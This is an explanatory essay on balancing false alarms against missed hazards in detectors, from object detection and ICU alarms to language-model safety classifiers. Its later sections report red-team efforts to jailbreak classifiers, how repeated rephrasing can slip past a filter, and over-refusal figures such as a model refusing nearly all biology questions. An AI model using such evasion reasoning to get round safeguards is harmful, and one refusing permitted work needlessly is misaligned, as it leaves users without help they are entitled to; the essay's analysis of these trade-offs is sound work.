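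The right amount to subtract is also uncertain. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out that a network of limited capacity may not reproduce the class frequencies exactly, and proposes estimating the amount from the model's own predictions. The shortage of examples is a more basic limit. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains that a model fitted to a few examples of a rare class can group those examples tightly while new ones remain scattered. If the training data contain ten overturned lorries, all in daylight, logit adjustment raises the score of anything that resembles those ten, but the model may still mistake a lorry overturned at night for background.

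Both remedies also depend on how the hazards are labeled. In the example, the two kinds of hazard share one label, so the correction is 9.2 for both. The rare kind occurs once in a million inputs, which corresponds to an offset of −13.8, but a correction can use that figure only if someone labels the rare kind separately.

Easy harmless examples can also dominate training because there are so many of them. Focal loss reduces their influence by multiplying the usual penalty for each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label and γ is often 2. A patch of empty road that the model correctly rates as 99% likely to be harmless keeps only a ten-thousandth of its penalty, while a difficult example keeps most of it.

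A wrong label makes an example look difficult. Suppose someone has labelled a real hazard "harmless" and the model gives it a 90% chance of being a hazard. Under the usual penalty, this example counts about 230 times as much as the patch of empty road. Under focal loss with γ = 2, it counts about 1.9 million times as much. Focal loss therefore works best with accurate labels, and labels collected from false alarms often contain errors.

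### Retraining on false alarms

Object detectors examine many regions in each image, and almost all of them are background. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) puts the ratio of background to objects as high as ten million to one in modern datasets. Most of the background is easy to recognise, so developers retrain the detector on the parts it wrongly marks as objects, a method called hard-negative mining. *Face Detection using Deep Learning* (2017) uses it to improve a face detector.

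Mining false alarms for training data can lower the scores of real hazards even if every label is correct. Suppose that 20 stopped vehicles and 20 road signs in the training data look the same to the model, so it gives each of them a 50% chance of being a hazard. The developers then collect 500 false alarms from similar signs and add them as harmless examples. If the model still can't tell the vehicles from the signs, its estimate for both falls to 20/540, or about 4%. This is too low because signs are no more common on the road than before, and the developers added only the alarms that turned out to be false. Adding the true alarms from the same period as well would have kept the proportions right.

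Some developers limit the weight of mined examples for this reason. *Detecting Mammals in UAV Images* (2018) describes a detector for rare animals in drone photographs. Its developers trained it normally for 80 rounds, then gave extra weight to the background patches with the highest animal scores. They set this weight to half that of the animals, to stop the model "from forgetting the animal appearances".

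In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018), Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested an automatic way to find false alarms. They ran face and pedestrian detectors on online videos and looked for confident detections that appeared in one frame but not in the frame before or after. They treated these detections as false alarms and retrained the detectors on them.

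Most of the flickers were false alarms, but many were real objects. The researchers checked 328 flickers from the pedestrian detector by hand and found that 244 were background and 21 were ambiguous. The remaining 63 or so, nearly a fifth, were real pedestrians that the method would have labelled as background. The labels for faces were much more accurate, since only 16 of 511 flickers were real faces.

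The real objects among the flickers are likely to be the hard ones to detect. In the discussion of persistence rules, a detector finds an easy object in 90% of frames and a hard one in 40%. If the frames are independent, 1% of the easy object's detections have no detection in the frame before or after, compared with 36% of the hard object's. Each detection of the hard object is therefore 36 times as likely to become a false example of background.

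Retraining on mined false alarms still helped one of the pedestrian detectors. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, fell from 23.8% to 18.8%, while extra training without the mined examples reduced it only to 22.4%. The retraining therefore improved the ROC curve, as expected if the model learns a real difference between pedestrians and false alarms. With a stronger pedestrian detector, the mined examples helped only at low false-alarm rates and reduced recall at higher ones.

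Jin and colleagues also mined the opposite error, in which a detector loses an object for one frame between two detections. Retraining the stronger detector on these missed objects alone gave a miss rate of 8.7%, and adding the false alarms raised it to 9.1%. A third detector, trained with focal loss to find faces, got slightly worse when they added mined data. They suspected that focal loss had amplified the effect of wrong labels in the mined data.

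Few studies have directly tested how retraining affects the detection of rare hazards. Jin and colleagues measured recall on pedestrians in general, so their results don't show whether the additional pedestrians missed were unusual ones. A direct test would retrain a detector on its false alarms and then measure recall on a separately labelled rare hazard that resembles them. There is good reason to expect that retraining lowers recall on such hazards, but without these tests it is hard to estimate by how much.

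### When a dismissal becomes a label

Checking every alarm by hand is expensive, so developers often infer the labels from what people did. If a driver did not brake after a warning, or a user dismissed an alert, the software records a false alarm. Tesla's whitelist plan similarly counted safe passes as proof that an object was harmless.

Such labels are usually right, because most alarms are false. But a driver may fail to brake because they steered around the obstacle, or because they never saw it. The driver in the San Antonio crash was barely watching the road. If the Honda had pulled away just in time, the alarm would have been labeled false based on his braking. The labels are therefore least reliable when the driver is inattentive and most needs a warning.

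Computer security relies heavily on this kind of label. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that remove harmless alerts before an analyst sees them. It reports that developers commonly train these filters on analysts' past decisions, which may be out of date. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one system, AACT, that closes harmless alerts automatically by imitating analysts' actions.

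Ndichu and colleagues add that filters in production typically have to miss fewer than 2% of real attacks. They cite measurements from one large organisation where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. If a rare kind of attack makes up 1% of all attacks, a filter could miss every instance of it and stay within the 2% limit. If the miss rate is based on analysts' decisions, it also leaves out real attacks that the analysts dismissed.

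The problem can grow when the filter's output shapes the next round of training data. If analysts investigate only the alerts that pass the filter, and everything else enters the records as harmless, then every recorded attack is one that the filter let through. Its measured recall is therefore 100%, however many attacks it missed. Training the next version on these records pushes it further toward giving low scores to the kinds of attack the filter missed.

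Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated a feedback loop with hospital records. They trained models to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die within 48 hours, and updated them each year on new data. They assumed the worst case, in which every wrong prediction of death came true because doctors switched the patient to palliative care. The wrong predictions then entered the next year's data as correct ones. The models got worse at predicting the true outcomes, though their performance could look stable when measured against the corrupted labels.

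The threshold affected how fast this happened. A common method picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are true. In the hospital data, that threshold had a false-alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate led to better models in the long run because fewer errors fed back into the data. Correcting a random half of the wrong labels helped more than choosing a threshold that halved the initial error rate.

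Adam and colleagues studied only false alarms that corrupt labels, but they state that the same results hold for misses. If so, a threshold that suppresses more alarms would make a hazard filter deteriorate faster, not slower. They also note that a silent trial, the medical counterpart of shadow mode, can't reveal the feedback loop, because a model can't influence its future labels if no one acts on its output.

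*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that when models retrain partly on their own outputs, good calibration limits how far their biases grow.

Language models can filter alerts without learning from analysts' past decisions, but they also close alerts about real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that decided which of 114 alerts from a simulated company network an analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it received included part of an attack. The share of attacks that reached an analyst fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

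One response is to explain the consequences of a miss in the model's instructions. The prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) contains a warning that a closed alert might never be reviewed again. It also instructs the model not to close an alert merely because a search found no other sign of an attack.

### Cut-offs, overlapping boxes and average scores

Even when a network finds a hazard, later steps can discard it. An object detector typically proposes many boxes, gives each a confidence score for every class, and deletes boxes that score below a cut-off. It then removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much.

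*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines which steps lose objects in two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the detectors missed 29% and 33% of objects. The table divides these misses by cause.

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box in the right place, but every class score below the cut-off of 0.3 | 58% | 78% |
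| No box in the right place | 20% | 6% |
| Object mistaken for another class | 12% | 10% |
| Correct box deleted as a duplicate | 7% | 7% |
| Box moved away from the object | 3% | 0.1% |

In most misses, the detector located the object but then treated it as background. This caused 83% to 95% of the misses in pictures from robots exploring underground. Lowering the cut-off below 0.3 would recover some of these objects but add false detections. The number recovered would depend on how far below 0.3 the objects scored.

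The detectors more often confused one class with another in pictures of objects at unusual angles. This confusion is itself dangerous in software like Uber's, which erased an object's history when its class changed.

Duplicate removal is a smaller problem, and it mostly affects objects that stand close together. If two people's boxes are the same size and level with each other, they overlap by more than the usual limit of 50% when one is shifted sideways by less than a third of its width. The procedure then deletes one of the boxes. The car should still brake for the other person, so the loss matters more for counting people than for avoiding them. The loss is more serious when the remaining box is in the wrong place.

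Filters that reduce a fire detector's false alarms can also make it miss real fires. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) added filters for colour, confidence and size to a detector and tested it on 4,306 photographs. The false-alarm rate fell from 19.4% to 8.9%, but recall also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour filter alone caused more than half of the lost detections. It rejects a fire of the wrong colour however high the network's confidence score.

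The developers designed the filters for video, where the system also waits for a detection to persist. In a test on 49 clips, the full system detected 23 of 24 fires and cut false alarms from 52% of harmless clips to 4%. This is a much better result, but with only 24 fires, true recall could plausibly be as low as 79%.

Average scores can hide such losses when developers choose between models or thresholds. At one hazard per 10,000 inputs, a model that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. Its F1 score would be zero, but F1 still counts each miss the same as each false alarm. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* notes that developers usually compare a model's old and updated versions on overall performance, although an update that is better on average can make errors that the old version did not.

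Setting a target for recall is safer, but an average target can still hide low recall for some hazards. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), the developers set thresholds so that two detectors would catch 95% of images containing fire or smoke. Both caught more than 99% of images with fire and smoke together, but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors did worst where an early warning is most useful. The most convincing false alarms included a forest in fog and clouds over mountains. Retraining on those images to reduce false alarms could make the detectors miss even more smoke.

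### The 2015 challenge on intensive-care alarms

Some of the best data on what false-alarm suppression removes come from intensive-care monitors. In 2015, PhysioNet, which publishes medical data for research, and the conference Computing in Cardiology invited teams to write software that recognises false heart-rhythm alarms. The contest, described in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015), is unusually informative because experts had judged every alarm and all the programs ran on the same hidden test set.

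The data came from four hospitals in the US and Europe and covered 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening conditions, such as asystole, in which the heart stops beating. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organisers kept it only if a two-thirds majority agreed on whether it was true. The teams received 750 recordings for training. Of the 500 in the hidden test set, 157 were true alarms and 343 were false.

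Each recording contained the five minutes before the alarm. In the real-time event, the software had to decide using only those five minutes. In a second event, which used half of the test recordings, it could also see the next 30 seconds. The score penalised a suppressed true alarm five times as heavily as an accepted false one:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5·FN),

where TP and FP are true and false alarms that the software accepted, and TN and FN are false and true alarms that it suppressed.

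In all, 38 teams submitted 215 entries. The table shows the winners of the two events and a vote among the 13 best programs.

| Method | True alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time winner | 92% | 88% | 81.4 |
| Winner with 30 more seconds | 99% | 80% | 85.0 |
| Vote of 13, real-time | 94% | 90% | 84.3 |
| Vote of 13, with 30 more seconds | 94% | 94% | 87.0 |

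The organisers chose the number 13 using the test data, so the votes' results are somewhat flattering.

The real-time winner suppressed about 302 false alarms and lost about 13 true ones. This is worthwhile only if losing a true alarm does less harm than about 24 false alarms. False alarms in intensive care disturb patients' sleep and slow the staff's responses. But all the lost alarms were for conditions that can kill within minutes, so many hospitals would probably want a more cautious filter.

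The scoring formula gave the teams only a weak incentive to avoid suppressing true alarms. Accepting every alarm would have scored 31.4 on the test set, and suppressing every alarm would have scored 30.4. At the winner's level, a program could make up for suppressing one more true alarm by suppressing about four more false ones.

The winner did much better when it could wait 30 more seconds, suppressing about 175 false alarms for each true one it lost. This ratio is imprecise because 1% of the true alarms in a half-sized test set is only about one alarm. The delay is long for a patient whose heart has stopped, and the relevant US standard requires monitors to sound within ten seconds of the event. Clifford and colleagues called the wait debatable but suggested that their result might justify reconsidering the standard.

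Rare conditions had little influence on the score. Only six of the true alarms in the test set were for ventricular fibrillation or flutter, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A program that suppressed all six would still have kept 96% of true alarms if it made no other errors. The training set also had only six such alarms, far too few to learn how the condition varies. A different team came first for each of the five conditions, which suggests that a single filter for all of them is a compromise.

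The best programs performed worst on ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that starts in the lower chambers. An older filter had the same weakness. According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, it suppressed 59.7% of false alarms and lost no true ones for the other conditions, but lost 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms.

The challenge did not test repeated alarms from the same patient as a sequence. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) warn in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, on the contest's website, that using earlier alarms to judge later ones could be dangerous, because an error on one alarm would carry over to the next. A filter that wrongly dismissed a patient's first true alarm might then dismiss the rest.

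Later programs have improved only modestly on the winners. *SigmaMedStat* (Ramachandran, 2026) cites a best published score of 83.08 and a deep-learning system that kept 93.9% of true alarms and rejected 92.1% of false ones. Both results are better than the real-time winner's, but the deep-learning system still suppressed about 6% of true alarms.

Ramachandran's own model uses only the last 60 seconds before the alarm, which makes the task harder. He trained and tested it on 498 of the public recordings, with class weights that exactly offset the greater number of false alarms. At a cut-off of 50%, it suppressed 65 of 158 true alarms, or 41%, but accepted only 15% of the false ones. If the scores for true and false alarms followed bell curves of equal width and the weights had worked as intended, both error rates would have been about 26%, so the model still leaned towards calling alarms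 false. One possible reason is that a large network can fit a small training set almost perfectly, so the weights have little effect.

Suppressing alarms only when the model is highly confident would only partly help. The model was more than 80% confident in 85 of its 117 errors, so this rule could still suppress true alarms.

### Unfamiliar objects on the road

A driving system's training data can't include every object that might fall off a lorry. Researchers therefore build anomaly detectors, which flag anything that doesn't fit the classes a network was trained to recognise. They usually report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar material, which makes detectors easy to compare at high recall.

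*SAFe* (2026) describes the main camera benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan. One part contains large unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, and the other contains small obstacles on the road. Recall and false alarms are both measured in pixels. The table gives the false-alarm rates at 95% recall that *OoDDINO* (2025) and *LARAD* (2026) report for several methods.

| Method | Large objects | Small obstacles |
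| --- | --- | --- |
| RPL | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| RPL with OoDDINO | 7.8% | 0.06% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 4.9% | 0.07% |
| UEM | 4.7% | 0.10% |
| LARAD | 2.5% | – |
| UNO | 2.0% | – |

The newer methods produce far fewer false alarms at the same recall, so developers have been able to reduce false alarms without simply raising the threshold. Results vary between datasets, though. On RoadAnomaly, another image dataset, UEM's false-alarm rate was 9.0%, almost twice its rate on the large objects.

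A per-pixel false-alarm rate is a poor measure of how often a car would brake for nothing. If the road fills a quarter of a 2,048-by-1,024-pixel image, a rate of 0.07% is about 370 pixels. Those could be scattered specks that later software removes, or one false obstacle about 19 pixels across in every frame. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) explains that the standard measurements count only the road and pavement, so false alarms on buildings or trees don't affect the result.

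Counting pixels can also hide missed objects. Suppose a test contains one large object of 200 by 200 pixels and 20 small ones of 10 by 10. The small objects make up less than 5% of the unfamiliar pixels, so a detector could miss all 20 and still reach 95% recall. Some researchers now label each object separately so they can count the objects a detector misses.

Lidar methods are much further behind. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) published lidar and camera recordings of unfamiliar objects, including buckets, chairs and surfboards that the researchers placed on the road. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that two standard methods, when set to catch 95% of the lidar points on these objects, raised false alarms on 37% and 80% of ordinary points. No car could drive with so many false alarms, so a developer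 using either method would have to raise the threshold and accept a recall well below 95%.

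## Safety classifiers on language models

Companies that run chatbots also search for a few dangerous inputs among a huge number of harmless ones. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use safety classifiers, automated systems that score users' messages and the main model's replies. These classifiers are often smaller AI models, and they are meant to detect content such as requests for help with biological weapons or signs that a user plans to attack someone. A miss can lead to enormous harm, while a false alarm usually leaves a harmless question unanswered, which researchers call over-refusal.

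### From a score to a response

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one classifier scores the user's prompt and another scores the reply as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. Anthropic trains both classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

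Because a single high score ends the reply, a long reply has many chances to cause a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that system, reduces false alarms by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, much as a persistence rule ignores a radar detection that lasts for one scan.

The newer system also has two thresholds. A detector called a probe, which uses little compute, scores every exchange based on the main model's internal activity. If the score passes the first threshold, a classifier that uses more compute also scores the exchange, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores passes the second threshold. The classifier doesn't score exchanges that stay below the first threshold, so it can't correct the probe's misses.

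Developers can respond to flagged content in ways other than refusing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes a blocked request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. OpenAI sends conversations in which a user seems to threaten others to human moderators, who can ban the account. If the moderators find an imminent threat, OpenAI may contact the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

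Each response needs its own threshold because false alarms do different amounts of harm. A user whose question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, but a banned user loses the service, and a police visit can frighten or endanger an innocent person. Under the rule that minimizes expected harm, a response that does more harm to an innocent user requires stronger evidence.

### A million flags per billion messages

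A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags a million of every billion harmless messages. If 100 severe requests are mixed in with that billion and the classifier catches 95 of them, only about one flag in 10,000 is real. Reviewing every flag for one minute would take about 16,700 hours, a day's work for roughly 2,100 people, and reviewers who hardly ever see a real case may stop looking closely. Automatic blocking takes no reviewer time, so a developer can tolerate many more false alarms there than at the review stage.

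Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system saves computing time in the same way. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second classifier cleared about 99% of what it received.

How often users encounter false alarms depends on how they use the model. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, someone who sends 20 messages a day gets a false alarm about every 50 days. A programmer whose coding software sends 1,000 requests a day gets about one a day, and more if the work resembles what the classifier looks for.

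### What the published error rates cover

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for normal use. They paid outside testers to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But success varied widely by question, from four successful reports on the hardest to more than 30 on the easiest, so results on these ten questions are weak evidence of how the classifier would handle others.

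For a more practical version, which covered chemical weapons, the researchers first set limits on false alarms, meaning needless refusals. They then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) within those limits. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a benchmark made up largely of harmless prompts that look harmful. Harmless prompts can measure false alarms but not missed hazards, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on them.

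The resulting system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from ordinary use, or about 19 conversations. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues used samples of similar size to test for needless refusals and misses, but all the jailbreaks targeted the same ten questions. The results therefore show how well the system recognises those ten hazards when they are disguised in different ways, and leave unmeasured how many other hazards it would miss.

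Refusals rose by 0.38 points on average but by more on chemistry questions, so the increase affects chemists more than most people.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Their testers tried to get answers to eight weapons-related questions. A method counted as a "high-risk" finding if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

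| System | Production queries refused | Test queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version with probe | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate of findings, but that rate is based on a single finding. If this version were no better than the first system, testers would have made about 3.7 findings on average in 198,000 queries, and would have made one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The refusal rate is much more certain because it comes from a month of real traffic. It is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, since some refusals were presumably correct.

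The testing took about 1,700 hours for the final version alone, so Anthropic did not neglect misses. But the many attempts covered only eight questions, so the test was narrow. Expert testers outside the paid programme found methods that worked against the two-stage version across the questions, which nobody in the programme had managed.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured both missed hazards and false alarms when language models screened toxin and benign biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. If each model's tendency to refuse follows a bell curve for each kind of sequence, with equal widths, the two curves are about 1.3 standard deviations apart for Sonnet and 2.2 for Opus. Opus was therefore better at telling the two kinds apart, as well as more willing to answer. A third model,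 Claude Haiku 4.5, refused none of the toxins. These refusal rates understate the share of toxins caught, because a model could also engage with a sequence and then flag it as a hazard.

Here too, needless refusals are measured more precisely than missed toxins. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's refusal rate is 4% to 9% on benign sequences and 64% to 85% on toxins.

Developers also report both errors in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 covers harmful and benign requests separately, and reports very low over-refusal in areas such as its usage policy and user wellbeing. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the outside testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions in biology and cybersecurity, where its extra classifiers apply. Both results can be right, because the over-refusal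 rate depends on which harmless questions the testers ask.

The card describes tests of the cybersecurity safeguards by Anthropic staff, the UK AI Security Institute and others, and concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". These tests are useful evidence about determined attackers, but they don't measure how often the safeguards miss rare, severe requests.

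*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a classifier for images of child sexual abuse would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the company's existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. If so, the classifier is a better detector, because raising the existing tool's threshold to flag fewer images would probably have missed some abusive ones. But the comparison measures recall only relative to the existing tool, so it doesn't account for abusive images that both tools miss.

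To find such misses, a developer has to look at traffic that no classifier flagged. Anthropic did this in *Clio* (2024) and found that its classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

### Inputs that change in response to the filter

These classifiers face the same trade-off as radar between false alarms and misses, because severe requests are rare and missing one can do far more harm than a needless refusal. But a person can rephrase a blocked request to get past the filter, while an overhead sign can't change its radar echo. Air-defence radar is a closer comparison, since a pilot can fly across the beam to hide in the Doppler notch.

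If a classifier blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The true chance could be lower if the person keeps repeating one idea, or higher if they learn from each refusal. A miss rate measured on last year's attempts may therefore understate next year's. However, the classifier would block about 19 of the 20 attempts, and a detector that scores whole accounts could notice those blocks.

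Letting users see refusals makes it easier for them to learn what gets through. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, which it said let it target the safeguards narrowly, with very few false alarms. It soon apologised and made them visible. In a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

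Another difference from radar is that the same words can be dangerous from one person and harmless from another. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send identical requests, no classifier can distinguish them by the text alone. Anthropic therefore runs verification programmes that give vetted biologists and security specialists looser safeguards.

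### How Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. At launch, on 9 June 2026, the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

The first change made the safeguards stricter. Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique allowed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flags more harmless coding requests, but gave no figure. It described no attack carried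 out with the technique, so it tightened the safeguards because of a report and a government order, not known harm.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more kinds of harmless question, retrained the classifier, and found in testing that biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives no matching figure for misses. Anthropic says only that the classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful content and on research that could serve good or bad ends. The retrained classifier may well be better at telling harmful content from harmless, as Anthropic says, but the drop in fallbacks doesn't prove it, because raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced them.

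In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Users of its coding tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this is partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Some requests that Anthropic had previously meant to block are therefore now allowed. This change reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at recognising dangerous requests, so the 60% drop can't be attributed to a better classifier alone.

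Anthropic presented these changes as a response to customers. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In its system card for Fable 5.1, however, Anthropic reports that it kept a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and that the model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. It also reports that testing found no critical-severity jailbreak.

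### The account OpenAI did not refer to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about 25. Canadian police identified the account's owner as the attacker, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

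OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. A company spokeswoman described the threshold as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it.

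The automated detector had therefore worked, and the case stopped at the last threshold, a written criterion that people applied. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI, alleging that reviewers had identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled them. The commentator P. K. Sharma (2026) stresses in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested these claims.

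O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made the criterion more flexible, because someone can pose an imminent risk without telling ChatGPT the target, method or timing of a planned attack. A rule that requires all three can miss most real threats. For example, if people planning an attack mention each detail half the time, independently, only one in eight mentions all three. OpenAI also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases.

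O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the earlier criterion explains the lack of a referral, but it doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the shooting eight months later, because the police might have found nothing they could act on.

OpenAI began revising its referral rules several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. If the looser criterion was already in force by then, applying it to previously banned accounts might have flagged this one again. O'Leary did not mention any such recheck.

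The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI's automated system for detecting banned users who return had missed it. O'Leary promised to improve that system and to periodically review the thresholds of the detectors for violent activity.

OpenAI had good reasons for a high referral threshold. Hundreds of millions of people use its products, many of them for private matters, and some write violent fiction or vent their anger without planning to hurt anyone. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the law firm Edelson that criticises OpenAI, the company said that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which favours a mandatory reporting law, also accepts that a police visit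 can startle people and escalate into serious harm, and recommends that experts screen cases first.

A hypothetical example shows how many people a low threshold could affect. Suppose reviewers find 10,000 accounts with violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If OpenAI refers all of them to the police, and police visits prevent one of the ten attacks, the police will also have visited 9,990 people who were not going to attack anyone. Better screening would reduce the number of needless visits per attack prevented, but only if future attackers' chats differ from the others.

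OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Without knowing how many accounts reviewers examined, or how many referrals involved a real threat, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is now too low or still too high. OpenAI plans to start publishing reports in early 2027.

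## Why tuning favours fewer alarms

A needless police visit can harm someone who poses no threat, and a needless emergency stop can harm the people in the car behind. Engineers who suppress false alarms therefore often prevent injuries. But they also face steady pressure from users, who notice false alarms far more often than misses, and that pressure can lead them to set the threshold higher than the harm from false alarms justifies.

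### Injuries from phantom braking

In phantom braking, a car's automation brakes when nothing is in the way. NHTSA has investigated it in vehicles from several makers, and the table gives counts of reports from the agency's investigation and recall documents. The reports are allegations, and each maker collects them differently, so the table isn't a ranking of makers.

| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes alleged | Injury reports | Status |
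| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | about 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed June 2026, no action |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | 1,294 to NHTSA, plus Honda's own | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis from April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 475 | 3 | 2 | Engineering analysis from January 2025 |
| Daimler heavy trucks, 2017–22 | 347 | 24 | 13 | Engineering analysis from October 2025 |
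| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 376 | 4 | 4 | Recall, May 2026 |

Tesla's cars drew by far the most reports, but no reports of crashes. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the typical complaint. With cruise control on at highway speed, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. This often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. The braking ranged from mild (10 mph lost in three seconds) to nearly an emergency stop (20 mph lost in one second).

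Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022. Incidents fell to 45 a year by 2024 and 19 in 2025, and NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but stressed that closing it did not mean no defect exists. Complaints also coincided with recalls and media coverage, so they are a rough guide to how often the cars braked. The agency did not report whether the new software made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles.

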